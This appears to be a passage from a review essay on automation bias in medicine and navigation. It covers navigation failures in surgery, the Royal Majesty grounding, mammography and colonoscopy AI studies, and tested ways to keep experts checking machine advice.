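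### Recorded navigation failures

Older navigation systems have a longer record. Spetzger, Hubbe and colleagues (2002), in *Error Analysis in Cranial Neuronavigation*, counted 108 failures in 874 brain and skull operations over ten years (12.4%). They separated software or hardware faults from mistakes in handling the system, and concluded that the interface between people and the machine played the main role in the failures.

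A failure rate of one in eight operations includes crashes, which people notice without a check, as well as wrong crosshairs. The value of checking depends on how often the display is wrong while appearing to work. If only one failure in 20 were of this kind, it would happen in about 1 operation in 160, the break-even point for a one-minute check in the earlier example. The true number could be higher, because Spetzger and colleagues could count only the failures that somebody had recognised.

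Individual cases give a better idea of how surgeons recognise a silent error. In *The Spine Practice*, a talk for the American Association of Neurological Surgeons, the spine surgeon J. Patrick Johnson describes an operation in which a colleague used navigation to place three screws along one side of a patient's spine. Something did not feel quite right, so the colleague took an X-ray, which showed that all three had gone into the disc space. Somebody had probably bumped the reference frame, turning it on its mount. The surgeon removed the screws, and the patient came to no harm. In another operation, Johnson felt that a screw might be breaking out of the bone, so he stopped and ordered a CT scan, which showed guide wires in the wrong place.

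In both cases, a sensation in the hand led the surgeon to make an independent check. No questionnaire had asked about that sensation, and a log of probe touches would not have recorded it. Such warnings are hard to rely on. The three screws reportedly felt good as they went in, and the surgeon had doubts only afterwards. Soft tissue may give no warning at all. Johnson attributes perhaps 90% of navigation problems to the reference frame and ultimately blames the surgeon for managing it badly. This is one surgeon's impression, but his team now uses a mechanical remedy, taping the joint so that the frame cannot turn.

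Regulators collect many more cases but know less about each. In June 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned surgeons that navigation errors had led to deaths, serious injuries, and prolonged or abandoned operations. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) reprints the notice, which attributes the errors to many factors and finds no system riskier than the others. Mathias (2017) adds that the agency was working with manufacturers on clearer instructions for avoiding such errors.

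In a separate letter that year, the FDA gave counts for one product, Medtronic's NavLock Tracker, which attaches to an instrument so that the navigation camera can follow it. According to Becker's Spine Review, the reports covered just over four years, and most of the injuries involved misplaced screws in the spine. RAPS, a professional body for specialists in regulation, published the breakdown:

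| Type of report | Mentions another company's instrument | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Serious injury | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| Malfunction | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| Total | 28 | 168 | 196 |

Medtronic had tested the tracker only with its own instruments, and another company's drill guide may be a slightly different length from the one the software is programmed for. Of the reports that mention other companies' instruments, 46% describe injury or death, compared with 14% of the rest. The difference may arise because mixing equipment is dangerous, or because people describe the equipment more fully when a patient has been hurt. The FDA said the reports contained too little information to establish whether the other companies' instruments had contributed.

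Even a good breakdown of incident reports cannot give a failure rate, because nobody reports the operations that went well. The reports also contain little information about checking. A surgeon who touches a landmark, sees a 4 mm error and registers the patient again may have nothing to report, and neither does one who never checks but whose display happens to be right. Injury reports therefore include many failed or missing checks and few successful ones, however careful surgeons are in general.

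Reports can still reveal a fault that no single surgeon would have discovered. In 2019, Medtronic warned hospitals that certain combinations of its devices could misplace the electrodes that surgeons implant for deep brain stimulation. A surgeon whose checks on a different combination had all been clean would have had no reason to expect this fault. AuntMinnie's *Medtronic recalls StealthStation DBS software* gives a total of 33 reports, 11 of them related to injuries. The advice to users in the FDA's recall record included testing the display on several known landmarks before using the registration.

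### The TruDi reports

The makers of TruDi, the sinus system mentioned in the opening section, added AI to it in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

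On these figures, reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Reuters gives no count of operations, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from wider use. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. The FDA cautions that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident and that reports alone cannot establish a cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, says the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

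Blaming the AI is also difficult because its tasks do not normally determine where the crosshairs appear. According to the maker, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon has chosen. If the crosshairs were in the wrong place, the cause could have been a poor registration of a kind that surgeons faced long before 2021, or a software change that had nothing to do with machine learning.

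Both stroke patients have sued, and the defendants deny their allegations. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see the records or verify the claim. If it is accurate, the surgeon had no suspicion that might have prompted a check, but he may still have tested the display on a landmark earlier in the operation, and we would not know the result. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate the system's contribution from anything else the operations had in common. Without a recording of the screen and the endoscope's video, we cannot tell whether the surgeon failed to check or checked and was misled.

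### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A full account of experts who kept trusting a wrong position display has to come from outside medicine. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island. Its officers believed it was 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where it grounded. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from instrument records and testimony in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

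About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver chirped for one second and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change and steered by the estimated positions for more than 33 hours. During that time the ship drifted west by about half a mile an hour, while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

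The officers checked the ship's position every hour, but they did so by plotting coordinates from the GPS receiver on a paper chart. The map used the same wrong coordinates, so the chart agreed with it. The table lists the evidence on board.

| Evidence | Where it came from | Why it did not prevent the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | GPS receiver | Repeated the receiver's error |
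| Alarm for faulty positions | Comparison of the receiver with the autopilot's own estimate | Both used the same compass and speed readings |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Transmitters on land | The officers did not compare it deliberately |
| Depth alarm | Sounder measuring the water under the ship | Set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Buoys, lights and breaking water | Lookouts and radar | The officers misread or disregarded them |

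Surgeons face the same problem when they compare several displays that share one faulty registration, and each agreement between the displays may make them a little more confident.

The Loran-C receiver could have exposed the error at any point late in the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 o'clock that evening, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was by then about 14 miles from its displayed position, to the west. The Loran-C was correct at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. If the chief officer had answered a questionnaire like the German one, he might well have reported that he usually checked.

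The officers could have compared the position with the Loran-C reading in a few seconds, so effort does not explain the lapse. They already went to the chart room every hour to plot the position, and the Loran-C receiver was there. With $7 million at stake, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault would have meant an expected loss of $70, enough to justify the check. The system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have stopped seeing any need for a second source. The company's rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify what evidence to use.

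The officers also missed a warning on the receiver, which displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" to show that it had lost its satellites. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them while reading the adjacent coordinates. The Berlin students who opened a reading but failed to register it made the same kind of mistake, though they had known the system for only half a day and the officers were professionals.

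As the ship neared the coast, the evidence against the display grew stronger. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lane, and a radar target appeared at about the right time, distance and bearing. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and because the target fit the position on the display, he saw no need to. His successor on watch did not see the next buoy but told the ship's master that he had. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track, and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. This is automation bias in the strong form, since he knew of the contrary evidence and explained it away. He also deprived the master of an independent check by reporting a sighting when he had relied on the GPS. When lookouts reported red lights where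 there should have been none, and then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

One accident cannot show how often officers behave like this, and investigators studied this voyage because it ended badly. But it does show that officers can behave this way without being short of time. The sea was calm, visibility was at least ten miles, and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue. The autopilot had left the officers with little to do, and its manufacturer had warned in the manual that operators in that situation may fail to monitor it. This case does not fit well with the view that people neglect a machine mainly because other work distracts them.

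Time was short only in the last five minutes or so, after the ship swerved at about 10.20 pm. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a longer range, and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He went to the chart room to verify the position, then ordered the rudder hard to the right, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

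## Long-run records from screening and endoscopy

The Royal Majesty's officers had used their navigation system for three and a half years before it misled them, far longer than any experiment on checking lasts. Breast screening and colonoscopy have records on a similar scale, from radiologists and endoscopists who worked with machine marks for months or years. Biopsies and cancer registries later show some of what they missed. But these records mostly count the cancers and polyps that people found, so we have to infer any change in checking from the results.

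### CAD in routine mammography

American radiologists took up CAD quickly once insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that they used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the government insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

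Early results from practice were disappointing. Researchers followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced CAD in that period. At those seven, specificity fell and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity appeared to rise, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the increase could be due to chance.

Lehman and colleagues had far more data, from digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without.

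| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 who read both ways, 2003–2009 | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The last row is the most informative about checking because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD. They missed about 10% of cancers without it and 17% with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, since this was a subgroup analysis and the true loss could be very small or considerably larger than the observed difference. These radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it, so their patients may also have differed in ways the analysis did not adjust for.

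Neither study found that the effect of CAD changed with experience. In the earlier one, the researchers tested for a trend over the months of use (an average of 18 per facility) and found none. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and got the same results. If radiologists had searched carefully at first and then grown much more complacent, leaving out the first year should have lowered the sensitivity with CAD. This is evidence against a large change after the first year, but radiologists could have started searching less within weeks, or cut back too gradually for either test to detect.

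NEJM Clinician summarises a follow-up that extended the records to 2006 and covered 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity at the 25 centres using CAD fell by half a percentage point, from 91.9% to 91.4%, compared with three points in the earlier study. Radiologists may have got better at ignoring false marks, but most of the centres were new to the research, so the smaller drop may have nothing to do with learning.

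### Why laboratory gains disappeared in practice

The early laboratory studies measured how often computer-aided detection (CAD) marked cancers on selected mammograms. A mark helps a patient only if the radiologist acts on it, and in routine screening almost every mark is false. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. CAD would then reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who spent three seconds on each of 3,000 marks would need two and a half hours to find that one cancer.

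A radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark is therefore behaving sensibly, but will tend to dismiss the rare correct mark too. This is another example of the rare-target effect. The problem largely disappears in a laboratory set where half of the women have cancer.

CAD can also do harm that cancels out its benefit. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 85 of 100 cancers: 72 of the 80 that CAD would mark and 13 of the 20 that it would not. With CAD, they find 74 of the marked cancers, but they search the unmarked areas less and find only 11 of the others. The total is still 85, so the average shows no effect, even though they now miss nine of the 20 unmarked cancers instead of seven. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, unless the lesion contained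 calcium.

### AI in Swedish and German breast screening

Current AI has done much better than the older software. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

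The trial's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than about 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

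Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers that radiologists found. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78%, with 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.76 appearing later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure how many.

The interval-cancer rate is reassuring about patients' safety, but it is an insensitive measure of checking because many interval cancers are invisible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%). If weaker checking raised the number of such misses by a fifth, the total interval-cancer rate would rise by only about 6%, which a trial the size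 of MASAI could easily fail to detect.

The rate also combines opposite kinds of failure. In MASAI, two radiologists read mammograms with the AI's top score of 10, and one read the rest. An interval cancer that was visible at screening and scored 10 would mean that both radiologists had seen the warning and dismissed it, whereas a low score may have reassured the only reader. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, so both failures are plausible. A high score does not prove that the AI had found the tumour. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11.

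Germany's PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) recorded more of what radiologists did. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, a "safety net" appeared only after the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

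After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. The table shows what happened to the second-look prompts.

| Stage | Mammograms | Share of prompts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shown after a reading of "unsuspicious" | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist dismissed the prompt | 1,156 | 52% |
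| Radiologist accepted it and changed the assessment | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

The radiologists did not follow the prompts automatically, since they dismissed just over half of them. When they accepted one, a meeting of colleagues decided against recall about half of the time. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the prompts, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

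It is unknown how many of the 1,156 dismissals were right. If 5% of these women had cancer, radiologists passed up about 58 chances to find it. If almost none did, the dismissals spared over a thousand women a needless review. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

Errors in the other direction are harder to detect, because the software gave no prompt on mammograms it had tagged as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor a prompt. The shorter time need not reflect carelessness, since normal mammograms are easier to read, but the study's counts give some reason for concern. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal. In the comparison group, where both radiologists reported in ordinary software, they found 25 among 107,164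 mammograms that the AI would have tagged as normal. At the comparison group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

We would expect this pattern if the tag made radiologists search less. But a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the study did not assign mammograms at random. Radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may have switched to the ordinary software to report it, which could have moved those cancers into the comparison group. Even if the loss of 16 cancers was real, it was small compared with the 204 diagnosed after prompts.

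The study's designers had not expected some radiologists to read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI software, then switch to their usual software for the rest. The radiologists switched for practical reasons, such as better zoom and easier sharing of notes with colleagues, but doing so turned off the safety net for the mammograms most likely to need it. In the comparison group, the AI rated 3,140 mammograms suspicious enough to trigger a prompt, but no radiologist could have seen it.

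### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The AI that draws boxes around polyps during colonoscopy can analyse only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to wash the bowel wall and look behind its folds. An endoscopist who waits for boxes may do less of this and miss polyps that never come into view.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists perform without AI after becoming used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change.

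The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they already knew how to search for adenomas.

AI may not have caused the whole fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have influenced the findings. One is workload. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI, an increase of 74%. If endoscopists were busier, they may have searched faster whether or not AI had changed their habits. Data on how long they inspected each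 bowel would help to separate the two explanations.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and they had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have contributed to the drop.

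A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 endoscopists in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. Endoscopists counted as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

| Group and measure | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
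|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: at least one adenoma | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group no longer seemed to have kept part of its gain once the researchers accounted for who had done the colonoscopies. The three endoscopists with the lowest detection rates before AI did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

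For the experienced endoscopists, the result makes a fall in the odds of more than about 24% unlikely, so it conflicts with the Polish estimate of 31%, though not with a smaller loss. But the trial used a different AI system from the Polish study and excluded polyps under 5 mm, which people are most likely to overlook. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so both results could be right if endoscopists mainly became worse at finding small growths. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and not come to depend on it much.

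Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, also suggests that skill is not lost. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study "a reassuring signal". On present evidence, a large, general loss of skill after a few months with AI looks unlikely, but a smaller loss in some settings is still possible.

Colonoscopy AI may also help less in everyday use than in trials, as mammography CAD did. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, the rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. The gain could be this small because endoscopists ignored many of the AI's boxes, or because they followed the boxes and searched less elsewhere.

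### Losing skill and losing the habit of checking

An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have become worse at recognising them, or may still recognise them but search less. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the Polish study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. Three months seems a short time for someone with 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, so if AI was responsible, a change in search habits is the more likely explanation.

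A change of habit could also explain why Poland and Norway differed. In Poland, the AI was on some days and off others, so an endoscopist could carry a habit of waiting for boxes from one day to the next. In Norway, the AI was off throughout the last phase and the endoscopists knew that researchers were tracking their results, so they had time and reason to resume a full search. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by reminding endoscopists, on days without AI, that no boxes will appear. A reminder should quickly restore the habit of searching fully, but it would do little if the endoscopists had lost skill.

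The American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD provide better evidence that people can check less without losing skill. Their sensitivity without CAD was 89.6%, slightly above the figure for all radiologists reading without it. If years of using CAD had damaged their ability to recognise cancer, they should have done poorly without it too. They did worse only when it was on, which suggests that they still had the skill but used it less.

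Any loss of skill weakens an endoscopist's check on the AI, because finding polyps the AI has missed depends on the endoscopist's own ability to spot them. If the Polish fall reflected lost skill, endoscopists would catch roughly a fifth fewer of the cases that the AI missed. This loss could fail to show up in routine results, because the AI would still find most of the polyps.

Lost skill also makes each check less worthwhile. In the earlier example, the expert surgeon's stopping point was 758 clean checks. If lack of practice doubled the time per check to 30 seconds and cut the share of errors caught from 95% to 70%, the stopping point would fall to 278. Skipping checks would then reduce practice further, so a modest loss of skill could lead to a larger one.

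Trainees may never acquire the skill. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that experienced surgeons can test an AI's recommendation against a framework built up over years, whereas a trainee may adopt the recommendation as the framework. They offer no data of their own, and the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did not get worse after using AI. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial is weak evidence about people who learn with AI from their first day.

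### Records of agreement and override

The most direct evidence of fading would be a log of how often the same expert accepted or overruled the machine's advice each month for several years. None of the results from MASAI, PRAIM or the colonoscopy studies described here provides one. PRAIM comes closest, but its 48% acceptance rate is an average over 20 months, during which the makers updated the AI models three times. Eisemann and colleagues call that period a learning phase and say that radiologists' behaviour might change as they become more familiar with the software.

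A log of overrides would still be hard to interpret by itself. If a radiologist overruled the AI in 10% of cases one year and 5% the next, the radiologist may have grown complacent, or the AI may have been making half as many errors. The log would also need to record the software version, what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer, how long the second look took, and whether the patient turned out to have cancer. PRAIM's software already makes radiologists commit to a judgement before it shows a prompt, and the study recorded reading times and later diagnoses, so a similar system could record most of this information.

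Even then, researchers would have to pool many radiologists' results. The 110 radiologists in PRAIM's AI group saw an average of 20 prompts each, or about one a month. With so few prompts, a radiologist whose underlying acceptance rate never changed could easily accept eight in one 20-month period and twelve in the next. Comparing the whole group's first 1,100 prompts with its last 1,100 could reveal a change of about five percentage points in the acceptance rate.

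## Tests of ways to keep experts checking

Hospitals can try to keep experts checking without first waiting years for such records. Under the cost-benefit rule, a remedy can keep people's estimate of p from falling too low, raise the share of errors that a check catches, make checking quicker or easier, or make the checker bear more of the loss. Most experiments on these remedies measured whether people followed wrong advice, and few counted how often people checked it.

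### Practice with a machine that fails

Seeing a machine fail can make people check it much more reliably than a warning does. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with an aid that missed faults were far less likely to overlook its first miss in the main session than students who had only been warned that it might fail.

During the hour of practice, students wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done. This feedback matters because people can work with a failing machine and never find out.

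The remedy slowed the trained students, because they opened more readings while the aid was reporting no fault. The extra readings may not explain the benefit, since students who caught the first fault the aid missed had not opened significantly more than those who overlooked it. But the experiment had only 23 students, so it could easily have failed to detect such a difference.

The practice did not reduce acceptance of wrong diagnoses, so Bahner and colleagues argue that users need to experience failures of every main function. A surgical simulator could include a knocked reference frame, a badly calibrated probe and a shifted brain, and show that knocking the frame also makes the distance alarm wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude more pessimistically in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin result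 doesn't refute them, because the training reduced only one kind of error. The main session also came straight after the practice, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last for months.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If radiologists search an image before they see any marks, the marks cannot cause them to neglect the unmarked areas. This should help most against omission errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which radiologists saw CAD marks from the start. A poorly performing system made their readings significantly worse. In another experiment, radiologists read faster with CAD than without it but found a smaller share of the abnormalities.

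Having people judge before they see the aid's advice is also the only remedy here tested directly under time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment, halving the time did not worsen the results of people who worked this way. The participants were not experts, and the experiment did not count how often they checked.

Having experts judge before they see the AI's output protects their search more than their final judgement, since radiologists in Pesapane's experiment often gave up a correct first answer to follow the AI. The second look can also add findings. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung CT scans and then saw an AI's output. They changed their list of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. They also changed the estimated chance of cancer in 32 cases, raising it in 24.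 Their confidence mostly rose too, which helps only if the AI's output justifies it.

The main drawback of having readers examine images before seeing the marks is the reading time, but large screening programmes can manage it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in the Swedish MASAI trial first examined each mammogram without CAD marks and then with them. The trial still reduced the reading workload, because most mammograms needed only one reader. It had no group that saw the marks first, so it cannot show how much the order contributed to the good results.

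Surgeons could do the equivalent by pointing to where they think the artery is before turning on the overlay. This takes seconds, and recording both positions would also show how often they differ.

### Guidance shown only on request

Khan and colleagues tested a pituitary overlay that surgeons switch on with a foot pedal. While the overlay is off, surgeons cannot take the absence of a marking to mean that tissue is safe. Having to ask for guidance may also remind them that they are consulting a machine.

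There is little evidence that making experts request the AI's suggestion improves checking. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion for a mammogram. They still tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. The researchers added the button to measure how soon radiologists turned to the AI. No group saw the suggestions automatically, so the button may have reduced deference somewhat without the researchers detecting it.

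Guidance shown only on request is also useless against a danger that nobody suspects. In Germany's PRAIM study, for example, radiologists who chose their ordinary software never saw the second-look prompts. It therefore makes more sense to require a surgeon to press a pedal to see an artery's outline than to see a warning that the drill is near a nerve.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score measures how strongly an input matches what the software has learned. The match can be strong even when the software is wrong, particularly on images unlike those it learned from. This limits how well experts can use the score to decide what to check when time is short.

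Developers can test a confidence score by counting how often the outlines that receive it are correct. If 900 of 1,000 outlines with a score of 90% are correct, the score is well calibrated for those images. The same software might also give 90% to outlines in bloody or scarred tissue when only 600 in 1,000 are correct, and an expert could not tell this from the displayed score.

Even a useful score mostly shifts checks from some outlines to others. Suppose that 5% of outlines are wrong, and that the software gives a low score to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A surgeon who checks only low-scoring outlines will check one in eight and can catch at most 60% of the errors. About 2.3% of the high-scoring outlines will still be wrong, well above the 0.6% break-even point for a one-minute check in the earlier example, so this surgeon should check those too.

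Experiments have hardly tested whether confidence scores improve checking. In one experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, received simulated AI advice on chest X-rays with a confidence level between 65% and 94%. The level had no significant effect on how sure the physicians were of their diagnoses. However, the researchers had chosen the levels at random, so a physician who relied on them would have gained nothing. A proper test would compare well-calibrated scores with no scores and count the errors that experts caught.

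### Explanations and warnings

An explanation is supposed to give the expert something to check besides the answer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed one group of radiologists only the AI's suggested grade. A second group also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third saw the heatmap plus figures such as the density and shape of a mass. In a second experiment, all the radiologists could see the explanations, but some first watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both.

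Across the two experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and the AI's suggestion was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, whatever explanation or video they received. Each of the seven groups had only about 13 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. The heatmaps may also have been the wrong kind of explanation, because they show where the suspicious tissue is, while most of the planted errors were grades one step too high or too low.

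In the chest X-ray experiment, some physicians saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the AI's advice, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. A quarter of the advice was wrong.

| Type of explanation | Diagnoses correct when the advice was right | Diagnoses correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| A typical example of the disease | 85.3% | 26.1% |

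The boxes made correct advice more useful but did not protect physicians against wrong advice. With boxes, physicians spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to adopt it. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, the boxes would still raise overall accuracy from about 70% to 75%, so they may be worth having, but not as a way to make people check.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with an AI whose answer was wrong. For example, an AI might correctly point to a white patch on an X-ray but name the wrong disease. A physician who finds the patch may then feel that they have verified the advice.

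Results from other fields are more encouraging. Slides from the National Academies on human-machine teaming summarise 15 studies of automation transparency, meaning that people can see how a system works and what it is doing. Twelve found that transparency reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found that it increased it. The difference may arise because a plant operator can check an explanation against separate instruments, whereas a radiologist given a heatmap looks again at the same image that misled the AI. In surgery, an explanation might work better if it named an independent check, such as a place to put the Doppler probe.

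Brief warnings seem to do little to keep people checking. The video on AI's weaknesses had little effect, and in the lung CT experiment the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference. But existing attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else measured in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people who were not experts in the subject reviewed an AI's suggestions. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A few minutes of video may be too little to change attitudes that people have formed over years.

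### Planted errors in routine work

If people check less because they never find anything, an employer can plant things for them to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn afterwards that the image was a test, whether or not they caught it. They therefore see weapons far more often than passengers carry them, and supervisors can measure how many of the inserted ones they miss.

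Evans and colleagues showed that planting known cases is practical in a hospital when they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into routine screening. They wanted to measure misses and did not test whether planted cases reduce them. A programme to keep radiologists checking the AI would insert both cancers the AI had missed and marks known to be false, then reveal the answers.

The theories differ on how well planting errors would work. If people miss errors because errors are rare, planted ones should lower their threshold for reporting a fault, but also cause more false alarms. A surgeon who weighs whether checking is worth the effort, however, knows that missing a planted error harms nobody, and may treat it as a nuisance unless someone is tracking how many are caught. The attention account also predicts little benefit during a difficult step, when the surgeon has no attention to spare.

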